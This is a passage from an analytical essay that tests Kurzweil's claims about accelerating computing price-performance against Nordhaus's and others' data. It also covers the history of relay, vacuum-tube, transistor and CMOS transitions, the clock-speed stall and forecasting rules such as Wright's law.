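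Tuomi's criticism of the 18-month figure is fair for some prices but not for others. His examples show that Kurzweil was careless with individual entries, but they do not disprove the long fall in the price of computing.

### A break around 1945

Other series test the trend better than arguments over single entries do. Moravec's covers 150 machines, though it is not independent of Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil drew on its data. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than manual methods between 1900 and 1940, and that a further millionfold gain followed between 1940 and 1980. If both are treated as gains in price-performance, they correspond to doubling times of four years and two years. On these figures, growth was already exponential before the war and then became faster,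 which broadly agrees with Kurzweil.

Nordhaus fits connected straight lines to the logarithm of the price of computing power, letting the slope change every ten years from 1945. His results differ from Kurzweil's, and the table compares the two, using the curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines, evaluated at the middle of each period (1930 for the first row).

| Period | Annual fall in price, Nordhaus | Time for the price to halve | Doubling time on Kurzweil's curve |
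|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% | No detectable trend | 2.8 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The annual rates are logarithmic, so 69.3 per cent a year means that the price halves every year.

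Before 1945 the estimated fall in price is smaller than its margin of error. Even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval is only about 2.6 per cent a year, a rate that would take 27 years to halve the price. Kurzweil's doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 would require a fall of 23 per cent a year. A statistical test gives 1944 as the most likely date of the break, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the study, put the total gain in efficiency during the century before the war at perhaps tenfold.

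A 1946 contest in Tokyo suggests how modest the pre-war gains were. The US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan competed against an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus won four of the five events. Adding 50 numbers of three to six digits took an average of 75 seconds with the abacus and 120 with the calculator. This abacus user was exceptional, and Nordhaus doubts that an average one would have had nearly so large an advantage over a person with a pencil. But a chart that contains only machines leaves out cheap alternatives such as the abacus.

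The early data are poor. Nordhaus found figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, of which he considers 12 reasonably reliable, and some estimates of a machine's performance differ by a factor of three. An error of that size at one end of a 40-year series would change the growth rate by less than three percentage points a year, so it could not turn his flat trend into Kurzweil's. More seriously, *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, by the research group AI Impacts, notes that the data in his earlier version appear to differ from other sources by orders of magnitude, for reasons the group had not investigated. This discrepancy would affect his growth rates only if it is larger for some periods than for others.

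Nordhaus and Moravec disagree about the pre-war gain by a factor of about a hundred, and the available evidence does not fully explain why. One likely reason is that Moravec divides by the price of the machine alone, while Nordhaus includes operating costs. An adding machine needed a clerk to enter every number, so a cheaper machine did little to reduce the cost of a sum. They also differ on speed. Nordhaus estimates that the best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation. His study is more careful for these decades because he used historical sources and graded their reliability. In both series, growth is much faster after the 1940s than before.

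The claim of a single smooth trend remains popular. steve.blog's *Moores law over 125 years* (2023) charts the trend from the nineteenth century and states that the world wars made no meaningful difference to its long-term trajectory. On a scale with more than twenty powers of ten, a few uncertain early points can easily look like the start of the trend, though better data establish it only from 1945. Nordhaus places the break at the change from mechanical calculators to the direct ancestors of modern computers, when engineers introduced relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs within a few years.

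The fall in price after 1945 is beyond reasonable doubt, but it did not accelerate smoothly. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time gets shorter in every row of the table. In Nordhaus's figures, the price took longer to halve in each decade until 1985, then suddenly fell much faster. Only the 1945 and 1985 changes of slope are highly significant among those he tested. According to AI Impacts, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom similarly found in 2008 that growth in instructions per second per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up again. Their data came from a list compiled by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used for machines up to 2003, so their finding is only partly independent of his.

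More recent figures are mixed. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that instructions per second per dollar grew about 77 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014, doubling about every 1.2 years, which is close to Kurzweil's curve. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with benchmark results and processor prices. They find that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly, even after accounting for specialized chips and cloud services, but that the fall has slowed since the mid-2010s. Processor speed on a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, but throughput, the number of tasks finished in a given time, kept its earlier pace for another decade because manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip.

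Their series uses the price of processors, while Nordhaus's uses the price of whole computers, so it is not a simple continuation of his. Even so, a slowdown in the mid-2010s is the opposite of what Kurzweil's curve predicts.

### The table in the 2024 book

Kurzweil published new data in *The Singularity is Nearer*. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), the book's appendix lists the record holders for price-performance, from Konrad Zuse's Z2 in 1939 to Google's TPU v5e in 2023. The Z2 did its arithmetic with relays, so the table begins with the second paradigm and omits the census tabulators that began Kurzweil's 2001 sequence. It covers four technologies and three transitions, one fewer of each than his argument counts. It also leaves out the decades in which Nordhaus finds no trend.

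The rule for choosing machines has also changed, from picking famous ones to picking those that set a record for price-performance. The new rule is better in one respect, because it does not depend on what later writers found memorable. But a list of records can never show a decline, and a decade without progress would appear only as a gap between entries.

The new data support the post-war trend. In a 2024 talk Kurzweil said that the same money bought 75 quadrillion (7.5 × 10¹⁶) times as much computation as in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every year and a half. The implied growth of about 58 per cent a year is faster than the average of 45 per cent that Nordhaus gives for 1945 to 2006. The two men chose their machines by different rules and measured cost in different ways, so the rapid growth they both found is unlikely to result from either one's choices.

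The data support the accelerating curve less well. As Letters from Prometheus points out, Kurzweil's 2005 forecast implied that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, and his own table falls two orders of magnitude short, at about 10¹⁴. His 2001 curve had passed 10¹⁴ in 2016. From 2000 onwards he counts a less demanding kind of calculation, for which he allowed a factor of at least 100. This does not explain the gap, because the TPU is a chip designed for neural networks and its rating already counts operations of that kind.

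### Whether the data show five groups

Kurzweil labelled the machines by how they worked, not by their prices, so a long fall in price does not by itself show that computing passed through five technologies that each levelled off. Nordhaus sorts his devices into seven stages, because he adds manual and purely mechanical calculation at the start. His last stage begins with the microprocessor of 1971, while Kurzweil's begins with the integrated circuit, more than a decade earlier.

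His stages also overlap. The relay machines in his data date from 1939 to 1944, and the vacuum-tube machines begin in 1942. A handful of relay machines over five years is too little data to show an S-curve.

If the later technologies levelled off before they were replaced, growth might slow just before each handover. In Nordhaus's data, transistor computers replaced vacuum-tube computers between 1956 and 1961. Prices fell by 45.1 per cent a year in the decade before 1955 and by 42.5 per cent a year in the decade after it, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Kurzweil's theory predicts this smooth trend, since a successor that arrives on time hides the levelling off of the technology it replaces. But the trend is equally compatible with a technology that was not levelling off at all when something better replaced it.

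Telling these two cases apart would require a separate price series for each technology, continued after its successor arrived. The chart lacks these series because famous machines generally used the leading technology of their day. Vacuum tubes therefore disappear from the record soon after transistors overtake them, whether or not engineers could still have improved the tubes.

The largest post-war changes in the pace of improvement did not coincide with changes of paradigm. The slowest decade, 1975 to 1985, began a few years after the first microprocessor, well within the fifth paradigm. Nordhaus could not determine the cause or exact timing of the slowdown. Progress accelerated after 1985 within the same paradigm, and he finds it striking that such rapid progress came from one largely unchanged design. By his estimates, the price of computing halved about 41 times between 1945 and 2006,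 and more than half of those halvings came after 1975, so most of the post-war improvement did not require a new paradigm.

The chart also has too little data to fit a separate S-curve to each of the five groups. Each S-curve has its own ceiling, steepness and midpoint, so five would need at least fifteen constants, compared with three for Kurzweil's single smooth curve. The 49 scattered points cannot determine that many with any confidence. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil points to a visible series of S-curves in two other charts, but he makes no such claim about the 49 machines.

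## Histories of the transitions: what ended each technology

In Kurzweil's account, progress in the old computing technology slows first, and the slowdown pushes money and engineers towards the next one. Price data cannot establish this order, but historians have documented when engineers reached each limit and what they were already working on at the time.

### From counting wheels to relays

The tabulators of 1890 and the relay computers of the 1940s both used electromagnets to move metal parts. In *Reckoners* (1983), a history of the first computers, Paul Ceruzzi classifies telephone relays as electromechanical devices, which puts Kurzweil's first two paradigms in one category.

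Relays came from the telephone network. Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, made almost five million of them in 1921, according to Technics History's *Lost Generation* (2017). When George Stibitz of Bell Labs, the system's research arm, designed a calculator in 1937, he could use well-tested parts that the Bell system already made in bulk. The machine cost about $20,000 and worked roughly three times as fast as a person with a desk calculator.

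Relays were little faster than toothed wheels. Ceruzzi (1989) writes in *Electronics, Technology and Computer Science, 1940-1975* that the relay machines of Stibitz and the German engineer Konrad Zuse did three to five operations a second. The Harvard Mark I of 1944, which combined relays with toothed wheels from accounting machines, ran at a similar speed. Relays were more flexible, because an engineer could change a relay computer by rewiring it, whereas the Mark I's parts had to line up along a common driveshaft.

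Relay computers did not displace punched-card machines. Ceruzzi's list of installations between 1940 and 1955 contains only 16 relay or mechanical calculators, while IBM eventually installed about 5,600 units of its 604 model, a vacuum-tube calculator that worked with punched cards. Most offices with punched-card equipment therefore never used relay computers.

### From relays to vacuum tubes

Relay computers leveled off in the mid-1940s. Multiplying two numbers took 4 seconds on the machine that Bell Labs finished in 1943, 1 second on those of 1944 and 1945, and 0.8 seconds on the Model V, finished at the end of 1946. The Model V had two arithmetic units, so it could do 2.5 multiplications a second, but at $500,000 it cost nearly eight times as much as the 1944 machine. On these figures from Ceruzzi's *Reckoners*, a dollar bought about a third as many multiplications per second as it had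 two years earlier, although the Model V could handle a much wider range of problems. Ceruzzi concludes that engineers had no way to make relays switch much faster.

This plateau came too late to explain the move to tubes. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School began work in 1943 on ENIAC, an electronic calculator with about 18,000 tubes, and had it running before Bell finished the Model V. Franz Alt worked at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, which had both relay and electronic machines. He later described the relay computers as "an insurance" in case electronic computing failed.

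Earlier designers had avoided tubes because they failed often and used a lot of power. Wartime radar development changed this. A pre-war radio had four or five tubes, while a radar set had more than a hundred and handled rapid, separate pulses of current, much as a digital computer does. Employment in American electronics rose from 110,000 to 560,000 between 1939 and 1945. After the war, computer builders could buy mass-produced parts and hire engineers who knew how to use them. Four of the first five stored-program computers in Britain and the United States used the mercury delay line, a memory device developed for radar.

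Tubes made a computer about a thousand times faster than relays did, for a modest extra investment. Ceruzzi writes that the contest between them was "over before it had a real chance to begin". Technics History's *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017) recounts that ENIAC's success also silenced the engineers who had doubted that tubes could work in such large numbers. In London, Andrew Booth built a computer from relays to save time and money, but started replacing them with tubes almost as soon as it worked.

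This history supports Kurzweil's observation that a successor is usually already in use in another market, as tubes were in radio and radar. It does not support his claim that a slowdown in the old method drives the search for a new one, since governments paid to improve tubes because they wanted radar.

### From vacuum tubes to transistors

Kurzweil's main example of a technology that reached its limit is the vacuum tube, which he says engineers could not shrink further and still keep the vacuum. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he adds that people thought this was the end of exponential growth in computing.

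Smith's *Tiny Tubes* (2025) reports that by the mid-1930s Raytheon had developed "subminiature" vacuum tubes about half the size of a cigarette. The company sold them for hearing aids and, during World War II, adapted them for fuzes that set off a shell near its target. The aircraft maker Hughes later used 481 subminiature tubes in the Digitair, an airborne computer that weighed 120 pounds. Ciardiello's *Subminiature tubes in computers* (2020) compares one of these tubes with a transistor circuit board from an early 1960s computer and estimates that tubes could have done the same job in about the same space.

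Tubes kept getting smaller after the transistor arrived. In 1959 the electronics company RCA announced the nuvistor, a metal and ceramic tube about a third the size of the tubes it was meant to replace (Popular Electronics' *Nuvistors and Micro-Modules* (1959) pictured them side by side). Hackaday's *The Vacuum Tube's Last Stand(s)* (2026) concludes that tubes were improving rapidly until the market abandoned them. Much later, Axel Scherer's team at Caltech developed microscopic metal tubes in which electrons tunnel between electrodes (Physics Today's *Vacuum-tube technology is revisited to further shrink electronic circuits* (2016)). Engineers in 1960 could not make such devices, so they may have been close to a practical limit, but keeping a vacuum in a small space was not the fundamental obstacle.

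The main obstacles were heat, power and reliability. A conventional tube heats an electrode until electrons escape from it, so it uses power even when it is not switching. Engineers had also made progress in reducing power use. In the mid-1950s Raytheon advertised subminiature tubes that needed 54.5 watts for 1,000 circuits storing one bit each, or 113.5 watts in a faster version. Ordinary miniature tubes needed about 4,700 watts for the same work.

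Tube failures were harder to overcome. Raytheon claimed an average life of 56,000 hours, more than six years, for its most reliable tubes. Ciardiello calculates that a computer with 2,300 of them would still have had a tube fail about once a day. With 18,000 tubes, as in ENIAC, one would have failed about every three hours. Failures therefore limited how many tubes a machine could contain.

Transistors were not an obvious improvement on tubes at first. They cost about $20 each, while a tube cost $1, according to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999). TRADIC, which Bell Labs built for the US Air Force in 1954, was slightly slower than the tube computers of the day. Early transistors were also unreliable, and a computer built at Manchester University in 1955 averaged only an hour and a half between errors (History of Information's *Manchester's Experimental Transistor Computer*).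 But TRADIC used less than 100 watts, a twentieth of what a comparable tube machine needed (Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 14th*). In *Reckoners*, Ceruzzi names low heat as the transistor's greatest advantage over the tube. Kurzweil's measure omits this advantage because it ignores running costs.

Bell Labs developed the transistor as a solid amplifier to replace the tubes in long-distance telephone lines, not as a part for better computers. In 1948 there was little demand for a new digital switch, and manufacturers then needed a decade to learn how to make transistors in quantity with uniform properties. The 1956 settlement of an antitrust suit also helped, because Bell agreed, among other things, to make its transistor patents freely available. Transistors soon became cheaper and more reliable.

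Kurzweil's claim that transistors matured in a niche market is better supported. The first such market was hearing aids, in 1953. The early transistors were no smaller than the tubes they replaced and cost much more, but savings on batteries made up the difference within months, according to American Heritage's *1947 Fifty Years Ago*. Within about a year, nearly 200,000 of America's 1.25 million hearing-aid users had switched. Norman Krim, who had launched Raytheon's subminiature tubes, had persuaded the company to invest $2 million in transistors.

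The first transistor radio, the Regency TR-1, went on sale in October 1954 for about $50. Portable tube radios already existed but drained their batteries quickly (Smithsonian Magazine's *The Transistor Radio Launches the Portable Electronic Age*). Texas Instruments, which made the TR-1's transistors, used the project to show IBM that it could produce them in volume. Museu Faraday's *Regency TR1 Birth and History* puts output at about 100,000 radios and 400,000 transistors. IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr, gave the radios to engineers who were reluctant to give up tubes, and ordered that IBM build no more tube machines after 1 June 1958 (*Regency TR-1*). Texas Instruments later earned millions by supplying IBM.

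Manchester demonstrated a prototype transistor computer in November 1953, almost a year before the TR-1 radio appeared, and the Air Force was paying for TRADIC at about the same time. Radios and hearing aids gave manufacturers practice and income, but computer engineers were already experimenting with transistors and did not need the radio to come first. By 1960 all new computer designs used transistors throughout, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. In Kurzweil's account, tubes reached their limit around 1960 and transistors then replaced them, but IBM had decided to switch to transistors before RCA announced the nuvistor, a miniature tube.

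### From single transistors to integrated circuits

Separate transistors were still improving quickly when integrated circuits replaced them. Ciardiello maintained a Bendix G-20 computer in the late 1960s and found that its germanium transistors, a type registered only in 1959, had been out of production since the mid-1960s. He had to replace them with newer silicon ones.

The difficulty was assembly. The G-20's processor contained about 5,200 transistors and more than 30,000 diodes, and somebody had to mount and connect each one. Every connection added cost and could fail. By the late 1950s, engineers were trying several solutions. RCA worked with the US Army on "micro-modules", small units that packed separate components together. In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild found the solution that lasted, the integrated circuit.

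The move from separate transistors to integrated circuits did happen under pressure, since engineers saw a limit approaching and looked for a way round it. But the limit was on wiring transistors together, and transistors themselves were still improving. In the early 1960s an integrated circuit did the same jobs as a board of separate components, so manufacturers had to justify it by its cost.

### Other ways to draw the boundaries

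An integrated circuit consists of transistors, so Kurzweil's fourth and fifth paradigms use the same device. Sorting computers by switching device would leave three technologies (moving metal parts, tubes and transistors) and two transitions. Sorting them by how their components are assembled would group relays, tubes and separate transistors together and make the integrated circuit the biggest change.

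A finer division than Kurzweil's would include the move from bipolar transistors to CMOS. The fastest computers of the 1970s and 1980s used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. Their circuits drew current all the time and ran hot, and by 1990 IBM's bipolar mainframes needed water cooling. CMOS, which Frank Wanlass invented at Fairchild in 1963, pairs two kinds of voltage-controlled transistor so that one of each pair is always off, and significant current flows only when they switch. It was slow at first and was used early on in watches and calculators, where low power mattered more than speed. In 1994 IBM introduced CMOS mainframes, whose processors were slower than the bipolar ones and took several years to catch up.

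The change to CMOS fits Kurzweil's causal story better than any of the four transitions he counts. Heat was limiting the old method, and the new one had matured in a niche before it took over. Chip makers also made many smaller changes of this kind. In the decade before 1980 they used at least eleven families of logic circuit, and most turned out to have a flaw that ruled them out above a certain complexity.

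Part of the familiar division of computing history comes from marketing. Ceruzzi recounts that when IBM launched its System/360 computers in 1964, it promoted the idea of three computer "generations" based on tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The System/360 used hybrid modules, with separate transistors mounted on ceramic, so it did not fit clearly into either of the last two generations. Ceruzzi objects that the scheme treats everything before ENIAC as prehistory and measures progress only by circuit hardware. Kurzweil added two earlier paradigms to include the machines before ENIAC, but he kept IBM's three divisions and its focus on hardware.

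### Successors that failed

Several technologies that seemed likely to replace silicon logic did not. From the 1960s IBM worked on a computer based on Josephson junctions, in which a very thin insulating layer separates two superconductors. Electrons cross the layer without resistance until the current exceeds a certain level, when a voltage appears, so the junction can act as a switch. Junctions switch in a few trillionths of a second and use very little power, but they had to be kept in liquid helium at about four degrees above absolute zero. IBM had trouble making a fast enough memory chip and ended the project in 1983, by which time improvements in silicon had removed much of the expected advantage.

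Gallium arsenide looked more practical because it works at room temperature and electrons move through it several times more readily than through silicon. But its wafers are brittle and expensive, and it lacks a natural oxide as good as the one that insulates the gates of silicon transistors. This made it hard to build anything like CMOS. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used gallium arsenide for his Cray-3, but his company installed only one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Manufacturers have used the material in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones for decades, but it did not replace silicon in computers.

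Even industry experts misjudged which new technologies would succeed. In his 1975 forecast, Moore assumed that charge-coupled devices, a new type of memory, would soon be widely available. They failed commercially as memory because natural background radiation corrupted the stored data.

Ordinary computers also overtook unconventional designs. Brooks gives the examples of the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, both of which grew out of MIT, and Japan's "fifth generation" project. Each organized computation in a different way, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon outperformed the new machines and could imitate them in software. Rapid progress in an established technology can keep alternatives from developing. If that progress later stops, the replacement may have had few years of investment.

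### The clock-speed stall

For three decades, smaller transistors also ran faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k. Its capacitance falls to C/k and it can switch k times as often, so its power falls to P/k². Its area falls by the same factor of k², which leaves the power per square millimetre unchanged. With k = 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, ran 1.4 times as fast and used no more power.

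This worked only as long as voltages kept falling. A transistor switches off when its gate voltage drops below a threshold, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows about tenfold each time the threshold is lowered by 60 to 100 millivolts. By the mid-2000s leakage was so large that engineers could not reduce the supply voltage much below one volt. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor unchanged, because (C/k)·V²·(kf) equals C·V²·f. Twice as many transistors therefore produce twice as much heat in the same area.

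The clock rates of Intel's fastest processors for personal computers rose from 33 megahertz (million cycles per second) in 1990 to just over 3 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in late 2002, doubling about every two years. At that pace they would have reached about 100 gigahertz by 2012. Instead, Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and clock rates stayed near 3 to 4 gigahertz for years. Some recent desktop processors exceed 5 gigahertz, but mostly in short bursts.

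Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several cores, each a complete processor, on one piece of silicon. Intel and its rival AMD both introduced dual-core processors for personal computers in 2005. More cores help only with work that programmers can divide. If a share p of a program can run on n cores at once, the program runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast. With eight cores and 90 per cent of the work divisible, the gain is 4.7-fold.

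Kurzweil responds to the stall in clock speeds by saying that his law concerns calculations per second per dollar, and that raising clock speed is only one way to increase that number. By his measure, eight cores count as eight times as much computing as one, even if a particular program cannot use them all. His position is consistent, since he chose this measure long before clock speeds stalled.

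Faster clocks contributed a great deal to the trend Kurzweil extrapolated. *The Singularity Is Near* lists clock speed among the sources of better price-performance, and says that transistors had become about a thousand times faster in thirty years. The book gives a halving time of 1.6 years for the price of a transistor and 1.1 years for the price of a transistor cycle, which also takes speed into account. By these figures, speed supplied almost a third of the doublings in price-performance. Over twenty years, price-performance improves about 300,000-fold at the faster rate and about 6,000-fold at the slower one.

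The missing gains in speed from 2005 to 2023 would come to a factor of about 35, which could explain much of the hundredfold gap between Kurzweil's 2005 forecast and the best chip in his 2024 table. His reply therefore defends the claim that price-performance keeps growing exponentially, but not the rate he expected.

The stall is also a difficult case for Kurzweil's account of how paradigms change. Manufacturers faced a severe limit and had strong reasons to look for a faster switch, but none replaced the silicon transistor. Instead, manufacturers worked around the limit with the same device and accepted slower progress on tasks that cannot be divided.

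### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy

If chip makers made Moore's forecast come true by treating it as a target, no general law of technology is needed to explain the steady progress of integrated circuits. Brooks describes how this worked in memory chips. Companies that made 16-kilobit chips knew roughly when customers would expect 64-kilobit ones, so they had samples ready in time for the designers of new computers. The designers could plan products a couple of years ahead because they knew how much memory would fit on a circuit board.

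International competition pressed chipmakers to keep to the schedule. In the late 1970s five Japanese electronics companies joined a research programme for which the government paid 40 per cent of the cost. For the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips, most American firms tried ambitious new techniques and ran into delays, while their Japanese rivals upgraded existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Because costs fell quickly as production grew, latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. A firm could therefore lose by attempting too much as well as by moving too slowly. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months.

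Moore's 1975 graph of chip complexity included no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he wanted to show the most complex circuits that could be made economically and few products in those years came close to that limit. Noyce reprinted the graph in popular articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, which gave the false impression of uninterrupted growth.

Kurzweil answers in *The Singularity Is Near* that exponential trends extend well beyond Moore's law and occur where nobody had stated such an expectation. One of his examples is disk storage, where other engineers at other companies solved a different technical problem. The price of computing had also been falling rapidly for two decades when Moore published his first forecast in 1965, which supports Kurzweil's answer. Planning also cannot overcome physical limits. The industry's 2001 roadmap, a shared plan for future chips, projected clock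 rates above 10 gigahertz by 2010, and manufacturers did not come close.

Shared expectations therefore probably explain why chips improved so regularly, rather than why they could improve at all. That regularity matters for Kurzweil's forecast, which requires the next technology to be possible and to arrive on time. The roadmaps coordinated suppliers, chip makers and computer designers all working on silicon. Companies developing a different kind of switch would have to rebuild much of that coordination.

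## Other technologies: how regular is succession elsewhere

Kurzweil counts only four changes of technology in computing, too few to show how often a successor arrives on time. Other technologies provide more cases, and several research groups have collected data on them without setting out to support his argument.

### Envelope curves

Forecasters were drawing smooth curves over successive technologies thirty years before Kurzweil numbered the computing paradigms. The physicist Robert Ayres promoted this method, called envelope-curve forecasting, in the 1960s. The forecaster picks one measure of performance, such as speed or efficiency, and plots it for every technology that has served the same purpose. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the envelope is a single curve touching the tops of them all. The forecaster extends the envelope without having to know which technology will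 come next.

Particle accelerators were a favourite example. Between 1932 and 1960 physicists raised the energy of their beams from under a million electronvolts to about 30 billion, or tenfold every six years, by moving to a new type of machine whenever an old one stopped improving. Later they collided two beams head-on, which is equivalent to firing one beam of far higher energy at a fixed target. Measured by that equivalent energy, the Tevatron, near Chicago, still kept up with the trend in the mid-1980s, half a century after it began. The Large Hadron Collider, which set the current record in 2022, falls short of the trend by a factor of several thousand. New accelerators had become so expensive that in 1993 the US Congress cancelled the giant Superconducting Super Collider in Texas during its construction.

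The method's most famous success was a forecast based on aircraft speed. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, the US Air Force plotted the speed record in 1953 and extended the curve. The extended curve implied that vehicles would reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

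In Kelly's figures, the speed record rose from 60 km/h in 1905 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. At that rate, vehicles would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 2003. To get 1957, the forecasters must have counted rockets or drawn a curve that bent steeply upwards.

Neither kind of curve would have stayed accurate for long. Astronauts returning from the Moon in 1969 travelled at up to 39,900 km/h. If top speed had then doubled only every 11 years, crews would have passed a million km/h by 2024, but nobody has gone much faster than the Apollo astronauts. Airliners have cruised at roughly 900 km/h since the 1960s. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a successor. Propellers, jets and rockets had followed one another closely enough to keep the curve rising, and nobody could have told from the curve alone that the sequence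 was about to end.

### Steps and waits

Envelope forecasting assumes that each technology follows an S-curve. In the textbook version, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this in 2005 on 14 technologies from four markets. Most did not follow a single S-curve. Their performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and the paths of rival technologies crossed several times or never.

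In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best product on sale, judged by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt or energy per kilogram. They built a model called Step And Wait, which estimates the size of a technology's next jump in performance and the delay before it. The estimates draw on the technology's own past, the past of the other technologies and conditions such as the number of rivals. When they held back the last five years of each series as a test, the model predicted those years better than an exponential or the standard S-curves did. No exponential law held across all the markets, or even for every technology within one market.

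Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and took the lead again. An observer in the middle of that period could easily have concluded that gas discharge had reached its limit. This matters for Kurzweil's argument because a plateau that can last that long and then end is a poor signal that a technology is exhausted. Firms therefore cannot rely on a plateau to decide when to invest in a replacement.

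Some of the unevenness comes from measuring the best product on sale, which can improve only when a company releases a new one. Price-performance also rises when a company cuts its prices. The study is therefore stronger evidence against treating a plateau as a limit than against smooth trends in price-performance.

The study also found that recent technologies improved faster than old ones, as Kurzweil would expect. But where more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps after longer waits, possibly because rivals divide the available money and researchers between them. In 2001 Kurzweil was reassured by the number of candidates to replace flat chips, listing three-dimensional silicon, nanotubes and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. Having many candidates makes it more likely that one will work, but it may also slow that one's development. The study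 covers only products already on sale, so applying its finding about competition to laboratory devices is a guess.

### Information technologies across changes of device

The best evidence for Kurzweil outside computing is data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. They grouped technologies by function (storing, transmitting or transforming information) and followed each function through changes of device. Storage runs from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, transmission from single cables to coaxial and optical ones, and transformation, or computation, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. They tracked performance and performance per dollar for each function, and judged all six resulting series to be roughly exponential.

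Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed the six series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They fitted the formula

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time gets shorter by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point performance would be infinite. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so progress had been faster than exponential.

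This supports Kurzweil's claim of acceleration, though not his particular curve. Nagy and colleagues also tried his double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break, scoring each fit with a criterion that penalizes extra constants. The joined pair scored better than the formula above in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four. The differences were too small to settle which shape was right. The joined exponentials would fit Nordhaus's finding of a break around 1945, but Nagy and colleagues warn against reading their breakpoints as technological revolutions. They also note that a curve fitted to past data may predict badly.

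The series cover eight changes of device. Three are in computing, and the other five are new evidence. None of the eight ended the long-run rise. But the series include only record-setting devices, so new devices appear only once they have surpassed the older ones. Many years are also missing, so a delay of a few years might not show. Storage and communications also depend on chips. Kelly asked several engineers how closely the trends were linked, and their answers ranged from no direct relationship between chips and disks to a strong influence of chips on communications.

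The growth of disk storage was also more planned than Kurzweil suggests when he cites it as a trend that nobody had set as a target. Kelly reports that IBM, which held the patents, kept the growth of disk density at about 25 per cent a year from 1956 to 1991 to protect its profits. The physics of magnetic disks allowed faster progress. When competitors with smaller disks began to improve faster, IBM raised its target to 60 per cent, and by the late 1990s growth exceeded 100 per cent a year.

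Storage has since had a difficult transition from disks to flash memory, which stores data on chips. Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate told Kelly that he expected flash to hit a barrier well before disks did. Instead, the growth of disk density slowed sharply in the 2010s while flash kept improving. Flash replaced disks in laptops because it is fast and compact, but it had not caught up in storage per dollar when disk progress slowed. In the early 2020s it still cost several times as much per byte.

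### How far ahead trends can be trusted

Other researchers have asked how well past trends predict later prices. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies, among them chemicals, solar cells and beer. For each year in a series they fitted the rule to earlier data only, forecast the later prices and measured the error. One rule makes cost fall exponentially with time. Another, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes it fall with experience:

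cost = B·x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants. Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, and the exponential was nearly as accurate. Information technologies improved faster than the others, but their prices followed the same kind of curve. Exponential improvement is therefore common, and Kurzweil is right that it extends well beyond chips.

The two rules do equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in almost every case. If total production grows as x = x₀·e^(gt), Wright's rule gives a cost that falls as e^(−wgt), which is also exponential in time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one rule misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. The price data therefore cannot show whether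 time or production drives costs down. This matters a great deal for a successor because, if Wright's rule describes the cause, a new kind of switch that nobody buys will not get cheaper however many years pass.

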